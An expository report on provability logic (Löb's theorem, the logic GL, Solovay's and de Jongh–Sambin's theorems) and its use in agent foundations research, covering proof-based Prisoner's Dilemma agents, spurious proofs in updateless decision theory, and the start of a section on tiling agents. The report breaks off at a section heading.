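# Is provability logic still worth learning for agent foundations research?

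## What is provability logic, and how much of it is there to learn?

Provability logic is the branch of modal logic that studies what a formal theory of arithmetic can prove about its own proofs. Modal logic adds one symbol to ordinary propositional logic, the box (□), which philosophers usually read as "it is necessary that". Provability logic reads it as "it is provable in the theory that". The theory is normally Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The subject grew out of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems and a later theorem of Martin Löb, and researchers in several countries proved its main results in the 1970s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Provability Logic*).

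Agent foundations research seeks exact mathematical accounts of agents, their reasoning and their goals, as groundwork for AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend). Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes it as trying to understand a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical methods. Between about 2013 and 2016, provability logic was one of its main tools, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the 2015 *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares told aspiring researchers that the institute's toy models of interacting agents "make heavy use of provability logic". Notes added in 2019 and 2022 warn that the guide has been only lightly updated since 2015 and direct newcomers elsewhere. A December 2025 survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, describes agent foundations by topics such as agency, optimization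 strength, decision theory and abstractions, without mentioning provability. Newcomers therefore find older papers that assume knowledge of provability logic and newer ones that mostly start from other mathematics, and they have to decide how much of the logic to learn. The material ranges from the central theorem, which has a twelve-line proof, to the standard textbook, which has 316 pages.

### Proofs as numbers

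The language of PA has symbols for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, but none for sentences or proofs. Gödel therefore assigned a code number to every formula and every finite sequence of formulas. Whether n codes a correct proof of the sentence with code m is then a question about two numbers, which a computer could answer by checking the proof line by line. Arithmetic can express every computable relation, so it contains a formula Prf(n, m) that is true exactly when n codes a proof of the sentence with code m, and PA settles each particular case correctly. Prov(m) is the formula "there is an n such that Prf(n, m)", which is true exactly when the sentence with code m has a proof. □φ abbreviates Prov applied to the code of φ. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the online textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, points out that this notation is slightly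 misleading, because □φ contains the numeral for φ's code rather than φ itself.

□φ is easily confused with "PA proves φ", which logicians write PA ⊢ φ. □φ is a sentence of arithmetic, while PA ⊢ φ is a statement about PA made from outside it. They always agree in truth value, since □φ is true of the natural numbers exactly when PA has a proof of φ, but PA cannot always prove or refute □φ.

Suppose PA ⊢ φ. Then some number codes a proof of φ, and PA proves that it does, so PA ⊢ □φ. But PA does not prove φ → □φ for every φ. Let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction, say 0 ≠ 0, and let φ be ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA. This sentence is true (assuming, as nearly everyone does, that PA is consistent), but by Gödel's second theorem, proved below, PA does not prove it. So φ is true and □φ is false, which makes φ → □φ false. Since all of PA's theorems are true, PA does not prove this implication.

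The opposite direction can fail too. If we add □⊥ to PA as an axiom, the resulting theory is consistent, because PA cannot refute □⊥, but it proves the false sentence that PA proves a contradiction. PA itself never proves □φ without also proving φ, because PA's theorems are true, but PA's own proofs cannot in general use that fact. Löb's theorem makes this restriction precise.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

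The proof uses very little information about Prov. Three properties are enough, which David Hilbert and Paul Bernays first formulated in 1939 and Löb later simplified. Logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- D1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- D2. PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- D3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the earlier observation that PA can verify any actual proof. D2 holds because adding one line to a proof of φ → χ followed by a proof of φ gives a proof of χ, and PA can carry out this reasoning about codes. D3 is D1 formalized as a theorem of PA. Proving it requires reproducing the argument for D1 inside arithmetic. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes this as "about a dozen pages of tedious tinkering" and omits it.

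The tedium delayed computer verification. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) gave the first complete machine-checked proofs of both incompleteness theorems that stay wholly within arithmetic, using the proof assistant Lean. Earlier versions took some of the facts as axioms or worked with finite sets instead of numbers. A direct approach to the second theorem would have meant working in "a formal system inside a formal system inside a formal system". Saitou and Noguchi avoided much of this by reasoning about models of the theory instead of writing out formal derivations. A student who takes D1 to D3 on trust can skip all of it and still follow everything below.

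Another ingredient is the diagonal lemma, Gödel's technique for building self-referential sentences. For any formula C(x), there is a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to C applied to ψ's code.

Löb's theorem answers a question that Leon Henkin raised in 1952. Gödel had considered a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, H ↔ □H. Löb proved that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. H satisfies this condition by construction, so PA proves H.

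For the proof, suppose PA ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Then each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), one half of line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by D2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by D3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
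8. □φ → φ, the supposition.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by D1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The supposition enters only at line 8. Up to that point, PA has shown only that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. The supposition then allows the step from "φ is provable" to "φ", which completes the argument. The argument follows the pattern of Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Since every sentence follows from its own truth, this reasoning would prove every sentence if it used "true". With "provable" instead, it gives a theorem that shows for which sentences φ the step from □φ to φ is available.

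Everything PA proves is true, so the implication □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ") is true for every φ. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only when it already proves φ, which makes the implication trivial. If PA leaves φ undecided, it can't prove the implication.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. In propositional logic, ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. If PA proved its own consistency, ¬□⊥, it would therefore prove □⊥ → ⊥, and by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove that it is. The argument depends on rewriting "not A" as "if A, then a contradiction", which is easy to miss. *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* (LaVictoire, 2015) gave the consequence in a single sentence, and one reader reported spending fifteen minutes without seeing how it followed.

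PA can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ. If we call this sentence S, PA proves □S → S using D2 and D3, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

### The logic GL and its models

GL, named for Gödel and Löb, collects these facts into a modal logic. Its formulas consist of propositional letters p, q and so on, the usual connectives, ⊥ and □. It has three kinds of axiom:

- every propositional tautology;
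- □(A → B) → (□A → □B);
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's axiom.

It has two rules. The first lets us infer B from A and A → B, and the second lets us infer □A when A is a theorem. The counterpart of D3, □A → □□A, doesn't need its own axiom because it follows from Löb's axiom with A ∧ □A in place of A.

Unlike the modal logics of necessity and knowledge, provability logic does not include □A → A. Adding it would make the system inconsistent. One instance is □⊥ → ⊥, from which the second rule gives □(□⊥ → ⊥). Löb's axiom then gives □⊥, which together with □⊥ → ⊥ yields ⊥.

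Derivations in GL can be fiddly, and most people who use the logic work with its models instead. A model is a finite set of points, called worlds, with an ordering that determines which worlds are above which. The ordering is transitive (if v is above w and u is above v, then u is above w) and irreflexive (no world is above itself). Each propositional letter is true or false at each world, and □A is true at a world when A is true at every world above it. A top world has no worlds above it, so every formula □A is true there, even □⊥.

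Löb's axiom holds in every such model. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at a world w and □A is false there. Then A is false at some world above w. Because the model is finite and has no loops, we can choose such a world v so that A is true at every world above v. Then □A is true at v, and so is □A → A, since v lies above w. Hence A is true at v, which is a contradiction.

Krister Segerberg proved the converse in 1971, that a formula true at every world of every such model is a theorem of GL. He also showed that checking tree-shaped models is enough, so one can show that GL does not prove a formula by drawing a tree in which it fails. For □p → p, a single world where p is false is enough. A tree of bounded depth always suffices, so a computer can decide whether any given formula is a theorem. The worst cases are hard (the problem is complete for the complexity class PSPACE), though *A primer on provability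 logic*, an informal post for researchers in the field, suggests that formulas in practice may be short enough for this not to matter.

A theorem that Robert Solovay proved in 1976 connects the trees to arithmetic. A modal formula is translated into arithmetic by replacing each letter with an arithmetical sentence and reading each box as Prov. Solovay's theorem is that GL proves a modal formula A if and only if PA proves every translation of A. The direction from GL to PA is routine, since the axioms of GL are things that PA proves about Prov. The converse is deep. It implies that GL has no missing axioms, since every general law about provability that propositional modal logic can express and PA can prove is already a theorem of GL.

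Solovay began with a formula A that GL does not prove, which guarantees a finite tree of worlds with A false at the root. He then defined, inside arithmetic, a function that starts just below the tree and climbs it, moving up to a world only when its search reaches a proof in PA that it will not settle there. Each world is assigned the sentence "the function settles here". PA proves enough about these sentences for the pattern of truth and falsehood in the tree to carry over, which gives a translation of A that PA does not prove. The function actually never moves, but PA cannot prove that. Finding a witness to unprovability and then embedding it in arithmetic is still the standard method. *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search* (Becker and Sierra Miranda, 2026) keeps the second step but changes the witness. It treats the search for a proof as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If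 no proof exists, the refuter has a winning strategy in the form of a finite tree, and the paper embeds that tree without using models. For GL this is a new proof of a known theorem. The method's main advantage is for more complicated provability logics that have no suitable class of models.

The theorem also holds beyond PA. GL is the provability logic of every theory that includes a modest amount of arithmetic and proves no false statement of the form "there is a number with checkable property P". This is convenient for a learner because results about PA carry over to much stronger theories, but it is also a limitation, since GL cannot be used to distinguish those theories from one another.

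### Self-reference with unique solutions

The result that agent foundations used most concerns self-referential definitions. These have the form p ↔ A(p), where A(p) is a modal formula in which p may occur. Some are useless as definitions because nothing satisfies them, as with p ↔ ¬p, or because everything does, as with p ↔ p. In 1975 Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that neither problem arises if every occurrence of p in A(p) is inside a box. There is then a formula B, whose letters all occur in A(p) and do not include p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Any other solution is provably equivalent to B, and an algorithm computes B.

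Gödel's sentence satisfies the equation p ↔ ¬□p, which we can solve for p using the models. A top world has no worlds above it, so □p is true there and p is false. Any other world has a top world above it, where p is false, so □p is false at the lower world and p is true. So p is true at exactly the worlds that have something above them. Those are also the worlds where ¬□⊥ is true, so the solution is ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence, which seems to be about itself, is therefore equivalent in PA to the statement that PA is consistent.

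One can also check the solution inside GL by proving ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, or equivalently □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. From left to right, a contradiction implies anything, so □⊥ implies □¬□⊥. From right to left, ¬□⊥ is □⊥ → ⊥, so □¬□⊥ implies □⊥ by Löb's axiom, which gives □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥.

The calculation works because p appears only inside a box. The truth value of □p at a world depends only on worlds higher up, so we can start at the top and work down, and the equation determines p's value at each world. If p appeared outside a box, its value at a world would depend on itself. The harder part of the theorem is showing that a single formula gives these values in every model. Henkin's equation p ↔ □p makes p true at every world, in agreement with Löb's theorem. The equation p ↔ □¬p describes a sentence equivalent to its own refutability. Its solution is □⊥, so the sentence is equivalent to the statement that PA is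 inconsistent.

The theorem extends to systems of equations, where p₁ depends on what is provable about p₂ and vice versa. *A primer on provability logic* adds that uniqueness holds among all sentences of arithmetic, including those that no modal formula can express. If two sets of arithmetical sentences satisfy the same equations, PA proves them equivalent. This made the logic attractive for modal agents, programs whose choices depend on what they can prove about one another.

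### Three depths of study

In this report, basic knowledge of provability logic means being able to state and use Löb's theorem. The text for it is LaVictoire's expository note. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the note, lists its prerequisites as some experience with mathematical proofs and with writing programs, and no logic beyond the usual connectives. The note covers Gödelian self-reference and Löb's theorem first and leaves GL and fixed points to later chapters, so a reader who wants only basic knowledge can stop early. Such a reader can derive Gödel's second theorem, distinguish □φ from "PA proves φ", and notice when an argument about a self-trusting reasoner assumes □φ → φ without justification, but cannot yet work out what an unfamiliar self-referential sentence amounts to.

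That takes a working knowledge of GL, meaning the ability to calculate in it. *A primer on provability logic* is short and practical. It explains how modal formulas translate into arithmetic, uses the soundness and completeness theorems to move between the two, and covers substitution and fixed points. It says readers need not memorise the axioms. It doesn't use models, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers them. At this level, a student can solve systems of boxed equations and test a proposed law by looking for a tree in which it fails.

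An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* that illustrates the skill is to prove □¬□A → □A in GL. A student who knows the models can see at once that the formula is a theorem. □A is true at every top world, because no worlds are above it. Any other world has a top world above it, so ¬□A can't hold at all the worlds above it. □¬□A is therefore true only at top worlds, where □A is true as well. In arithmetic, the formula means that if PA proved some sentence to be unprovable, PA would also prove that sentence. The same reasoning works with any other sentence in the conclusion, so PA would be inconsistent.

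Full knowledge means being able to prove the theorems that connect GL to arithmetic, while working knowledge only means being able to use them. The text for full knowledge is *The Logic of Provability* (1994), by the philosopher George Boolos. Seven of its eighteen chapters cover the material of this section with complete proofs, including chapters on PA (with the details of the proof of D3), the box as an arithmetical formula, the fixed-point theorem and Solovay's theorem. Most of the others extend the subject to set theory, analysis, stronger notions of provability and logics with quantifiers. The philosopher Vann McGee praised Boolos for breaking difficult arguments into small steps and called the book "remarkably easy to read", but that is a logician's judgement, and the book takes far longer to work through than a primer. A student who has worked through those seven chapters can check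 whether a result about PA still holds for a different theory or provability predicate, and can read current research in the subject. That research goes well beyond GL, to logics with infinitely many boxes for ever stronger kinds of provability and to logics for comparing the strength of theories. One known limit, which Valery Vardanyan proved in 1986, is that no reasonable list of axioms captures the laws of provability in PA when the language includes quantifiers.

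## What could agents that act on proofs do?

The best-known result that agent foundations drew from provability logic concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who meet once and care only about their own scores will both defect, even though each would score higher if both cooperated.

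In the 1960s Anatol Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should cooperate rather than defect in the prisoner's dilemma, because each can expect the other to reason the same way and make the same choice. His argument is still controversial. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses a stronger and more exact assumption, that the players are programs and each receives the other's source code before choosing. Few real agents know each other this well. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), a workshop version of the same paper, defends the assumption as a limiting case, since agents that interact usually have some information about each other.

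### Programs that read each other's code

Two programs that each simulate the other and copy its move would never finish, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. In the 1980s J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program that avoids this regress by comparing source code. The program, which Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It can refer to its own code by quining, the programming counterpart of the diagonal lemma. Two CliqueBots cooperate with each other, and CliqueBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Moshe Tennenholtz later called such a pair a program equilibrium, because neither player would gain by submitting a different program.

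CliqueBot's weakness is that programs with different texts can behave identically. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy's code is enough to make two copies defect against each other.

FairBot considers only what the opponent does, not the text of its program. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise it defects. If PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, then the opponent cooperates whenever FairBot does, so no program can exploit FairBot.

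Vladimir Slepnev proved that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself. This case is harder to work out because mutual cooperation and, apparently, mutual defection would both fit FairBot's rule. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". Each of the following lines is a theorem of PA.

1. □A → B and □B → A, by the definition of FairBot.
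2. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of a conjunction yields a proof of each half.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. A ∧ B, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both searches succeed and both programs cooperate. This outcome depends on FairBot's rule, which is to cooperate only if it finds a proof and to defect otherwise. A program with the opposite rule, which defects if PA proves that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates, would defect against its own copy by the same four-line argument.

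The argument also works for FairBots written in different programming languages, and even for some that search for proofs in incompatible theories. For example, a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent will cooperate with one that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The second program loses its guarantee against exploitation, however, because that guarantee depends on its theory being sound.

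FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, the program that always cooperates, and so gives up a point it could have taken without risk. Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing this as decency, because people too easily think of CooperateBot as a trusting person. They compare it to a cold virus, which could mutate and put its host in hospital but almost never does. Nobody feels obliged to repay the virus by infecting friends. The case would be different, they grant, if the virus could predict its host's behaviour and respond to it.

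PrudentBot therefore adds a test. It cooperates if both of the following conditions hold, and otherwise it defects:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

PA+1 is PA with the additional axiom ¬□⊥, which expresses PA's consistency. The first condition makes PrudentBot as safe as FairBot, and the second excludes opponents that cooperate with everyone. PA alone would be too weak for the second condition. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, but PA can't prove that it has no such proof without proving its own consistency. If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copies. With PA+1 for the second condition, it cooperates with both and still defects against CooperateBot.

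*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* adds that FairBot against PrudentBot is a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by switching programs alone, and they could not both gain by switching together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium, because two defectors would both gain by switching to cooperation.

### Calculating the result of a match

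FairBot, PrudentBot, CooperateBot and DefectBot are modal agents, meaning that a formula of GL determines when each cooperates. The formula may refer to the opponent's behaviour towards the agent itself and towards simpler modal agents, but only inside boxes. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it treats two programs differently if their texts differ, even when PA proves that they always behave alike.

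Let p stand for "FairBot cooperates with its opponent" and q for "the opponent cooperates with FairBot". When the opponent is another FairBot, the equations are

p ↔ □q and q ↔ □p.

When the opponent is DefectBot, they are

p ↔ □q and q ↔ ⊥.

The fixed-point theorem of de Jongh and Sambin guarantees a unique solution, and we can find it using the models of GL. Since the equations fix every letter, which letters are true at a world depends only on the world's height, so a single column of worlds is enough. World 0 is at the top, world 1 has world 0 above it, world 2 has worlds 0 and 1 above it, and so on.

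Suppose FairBot plays against FairBot. At world 0 every boxed statement is true, so p and q are both true. At world 1, □q is true because q is true at world 0, which makes p true, and q is true for the same reason. The same step repeats at every higher-numbered world, so p and q are true everywhere.

Against DefectBot, q is false at every world. At world 0, □q is true anyway, so p is true. At world 1, □q is false because q is false at world 0, so p is false there and at every higher-numbered world.

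The value on which p settles gives the real result. Some sentences that are false of the natural numbers hold near the top of the column. For example, □⊥ is true at world 0, □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1, and so on. The solution for any match between modal agents combines such sentences with the ordinary connectives, so its actual truth value is the one it takes far enough down, where all of them are false. FairBot therefore cooperates with FairBot and defects against DefectBot. Against DefectBot, the solution is p ↔ □⊥, which Arbital's *Modal combat* also gives. FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA were inconsistent and therefore proved everything.

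PrudentBot's matches work in the same way. A proof in PA+1 is a proof in PA with the extra assumption ¬□⊥, so PrudentBot's second condition becomes □(¬□⊥ → ¬r), where r stands for "the opponent cooperates with DefectBot". If the opponent is CooperateBot, r is true and the first condition holds, so PrudentBot's formula reduces to □□⊥, which is false from world 2 down.

| Sentence | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | Result |
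|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| FairBot cooperates with DefectBot | true | false | false | false | defects |
| PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot | true | true | true | true | cooperates |
| PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot | true | true | false | false | defects |

The values always settle after finitely many steps. If a boxed formula is false at some world, it is false at every lower world, so each box can change only once on the way down, from true to false. The two agents' formulas contain finitely many boxes, and once a step changes none of them, no later step will. The outcome of every match between modal agents is therefore computable, although no algorithm can predict what arbitrary programs will do. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that calculates the results efficiently.

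The equations also show why PrudentBot has to check how its opponent treats a third agent. Suppose an agent X considers only how its opponent treats X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA then also proves that such a proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. X's formula now gives the same result for FairBot as for CooperateBot, so X must cooperate with CooperateBot too. Barasz and colleagues conclude that no modal agent can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot unless it refers to some other agent, as PrudentBot does with DefectBot.

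### Obstacles to a best modal agent

PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot, which raises the question whether some modal agent is best overall. No program is best among all programs, because for any program X, there is another that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Barasz and colleagues hoped that modal agents might escape such arbitrary punishments, since these agents respond only to behaviour, but they found three obstacles.

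An opponent can punish good behaviour. TrollBot cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against every agent that sensibly defects against DefectBot. More generally, whenever two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third that cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. No modal agent can therefore do at least as well as all the others against every opponent.

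The second obstacle is that an agent can be safe against all modal agents and still be exploitable by a simple program outside the modal framework. JustBot, for example, cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program can easily exploit JustBot by recognising FairBot's source code, cooperating with FairBot and defecting against everyone else. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because JustBot behaves exactly like FairBot in every match and a modal agent has to treat the two alike.

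Finally, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with an agent called WaitFairBot once WaitFairBot's parameter K is large enough. WaitFairBot cooperates if PA+K proves that its opponent cooperates and the sentence ¬□…□⊥, with K+1 boxes, is true. (PA+K extends PA by K consistency axioms of this form.) That sentence is true, so it never changes what WaitFairBot does, but PA+K can't prove it. An opponent that searches for proofs only in PA+K or weaker theories will therefore never find a proof that WaitFairBot cooperates. A modal agent's formula has a fixed number of nested boxes, so every modal agent is limited in this way when K is large enough.

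These results don't rule out every definition of optimality. Barasz and colleagues thought PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot or a JustBot to arise naturally, but they found no way to formalize that reasoning. According to a later, more pessimistic comment on Arbital's page, the evidence points away from any deeply useful form of optimality in this setting. The obstacles support that view, because a useful criterion would have to specify which opponents matter, and GL provides no way to do so.

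### Choosing actions by proof

FairBot plays one game by a fixed rule. A more general proof-based agent would take a description of any decision problem and use proofs to find the best action. The main attempts to design such an agent formalised updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. UDT evaluates a choice by supposing that the agent's algorithm has a certain output and considering everything that output affects, including other agents' predictions of it.

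In Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the world is a program U that returns the agent's payoff. The agent is a program A that U calls, and A has the source code of both. For each action a, the agent searches for a number u such that PA proves

A = a → U = u,

or "if I do a, I get u". It then takes the action with the highest u.

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. One box always contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a second box if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. In the program, the predictor and the agent call the same function A. PA can prove from U's code, without using A's code, that taking only the second box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so the agent takes only the second box.

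This design is attractive because the agent's proofs work out where it appears in the world, so nobody has to tell it. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) contrasts it with a version that uses a graph of causal and logical connections. Someone would have to build that graph and mark every copy and simulation of the agent, and Soares and Fallenstein knew of no general way to do so.

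### How an agent can prove its way to $5

The formula A = a → U = u is a seriously flawed way to express "if I do a, I get u", because in logic an implication is true whenever its first part is false. If the agent doesn't take an action, every claim of this form about what would follow from it is therefore true, including absurd ones. Benja Fallenstein was the first to notice that proof-based agents could act on such claims.

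*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presents the problem as a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The world program pays whatever the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Since the $10 bill is worth more, one would expect the search to fail.

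Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0". The derivation follows.

1. Suppose that PA proves P.
2. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
3. The world program then pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
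5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. PA can carry out this reasoning about the two programs, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. It contains no error, but P is true only because the agent rejects the $10, and the agent rejects the $10 because it proved P. More thinking won't help, since P already correctly describes what the agent does.

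Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent's design favours the mistake, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it finds none. An agent that looked for short proofs first and acted on whatever payoffs it found would take the $10 in this simple world, but this remedy is fragile. In Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), the world runs a long, pointless computation before paying the larger sum. Any genuine proof about that payment must work through the computation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. Slepnev also describes a variant in which a spurious proof leads to the correct action, so a correct action doesn't show that the agent reasoned well.

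Making the agent slightly uncertain about its own action doesn't reliably help either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always turns left and turns right only if a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning, so it keeps turning left. The probabilities are all well defined, but the agent needs to know what would happen if it chose to turn right while working properly.

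Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) traced the problem more exactly to the agent's detailed knowledge of its own search, which exposes it to spurious proofs. The derivation moves from "a proof exists" to "the agent will find this proof before a conflicting one", and that step requires knowing the order in which the agent searches. The step can't always be available. If it were, the agent could prove by a parallel argument that it takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent.

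### Playing chicken with the universe

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair that Slepnev built into the 2011 model. Before considering payoffs, the agent checks, for each action a, whether PA proves that the agent will not take a. If it finds such a proof, it immediately takes a. Researchers called this "playing chicken with the universe" because the agent threatens to make the conclusion of any such proof false.

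If PA is sound, the agent never has to carry out the threat, since doing so would make a theorem of PA false. The threat still removes the spurious proofs. In the $5 and $10 problem, PA can prove from the world program that taking the $10 pays 10. Suppose it also proved that taking the $10 pays 0. Together, these would imply that the agent doesn't take the $10, so PA would prove that too. The agent would then take the $10, and PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA proves only the correct payoff for each action, and the agent takes the $10.

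Benson-Tilsen doubted that this solution was satisfactory. The agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that the agent would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule also translates badly into probabilities, where the natural analogue is to take any action with probability zero. In the leading framework of the time, that might only have given such actions an infinitesimal probability. But Benson-Tilsen proved that something equivalent is unavoidable for the simple agents in the paper. These agents try possible payoffs for each action in a fixed order and record the first one they can prove. The only order that guarantees the best action starts with the highest possible payoff for every action. This order has the same effect as Nesov's rule, because an agent that proved it would not take some action could then prove that the action pays the maximum, and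 would choose such an action.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that uses this. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and returns the first policy that provably leads to the current outcome. Researchers eventually found that no separate rule is necessary, as a later comment under *A simple approach to 5 and 10* confirms.

Their example is blackmail. A researcher who has read the agent's source code can release a virus that will cost each side $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The algorithm first searches for a policy that provably leads to no loss. Refusing is such a policy, because the researcher's prediction depends on the same algorithm, so the researcher would predict a refusal. The agent therefore refuses, and the researcher never releases the virus.

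The algorithm finds the best policy only if PA can prove what that policy leads to, which PA may be unable to do in a random environment or among other agents that are also searching for proofs. The algorithm can also give wrong answers about other programs. Suppose it has to find the best option for a program that always outputs "Low". PA proves that this program never outputs "Medium", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the best outcome follows. The algorithm may therefore recommend "Medium" when "High" is better. It avoids this error about itself only because it acts on its own answers.

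An agent that acts on correct proofs can still end up with little. In a game that Slepnev devised, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. A person who knows only that the agent is an excellent predictor can write 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, its best reply, so the person gets $9 and the agent gets $1, even though the person is the worse predictor.

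### Assumptions and prerequisites

Most of these models assume unlimited proof search, although Demski and Garrabrant's agent stops after a long but limited one. FairBot defects only if no proof of any length exists, which no ordinary search could establish. Researchers therefore supply a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program ever stops, or define agents as formulas instead of runnable programs. Versions of FairBot with a limit on proof length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. The Prisoner's Dilemma results require each player to have a complete and accurate copy of the other's code, and proof-based UDT requires the source code of the whole world. Both depend on the soundness of PA.

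Barasz and colleagues answered "In a word, no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems meant that intelligent agents would cooperate in one-shot dilemmas. They claimed to have shown only that a better approach to decision theory is possible, not that it is practical. In a discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*, LaVictoire compared the method to searching under a streetlight before going further into the dark, since theorems are easier to prove about deterministic agents in formal systems. The hope was that many of the phenomena would survive the addition of randomness and limited computation. That hope has some support for Löbian cooperation and spurious proofs, but less for the chicken rule.

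Readers can follow more of this material with basic knowledge than they might expect from the papers' notation, including FairBot's cooperation with its copy, the spurious proof and Nesov's repair. PrudentBot's matches, the optimality obstacles and the versions of UDT written in modal logic require a working knowledge of GL. Full knowledge is unnecessary. Barasz and colleagues take the fixed-point theorem and the soundness of GL from an introductory survey by Per Lindström, and their proofs about modal agents never use the hard direction of Solovay's theorem.

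## Does the problem of self-trust survive the move from proof to probability?

A proof-based agent might be able to build another agent or rewrite its own code. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when such an agent would approve a successor much like itself. They called agents that do so tiling agents, because the design repeats from one generation to the next like tiles across a floor. A design tiles if an agent that has it doesn't want to replace it with a different one, in itself or in its successors. An AI system whose safeguards don't tile would remove them given the chance.

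Yudkowsky and Herreshoff worked with proofs because errors accumulate. If each self-modification carries an independent one-in-a-thousand risk of disaster, a chain of 1,000 modifications has only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding one. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk. They also required that the agent approve its successor without predicting the successor's actions in detail, which they called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A more capable successor will do things that its builder couldn't have worked out, so trust has to come from general reasoning about how the successor decides.

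### Too little trust and too much

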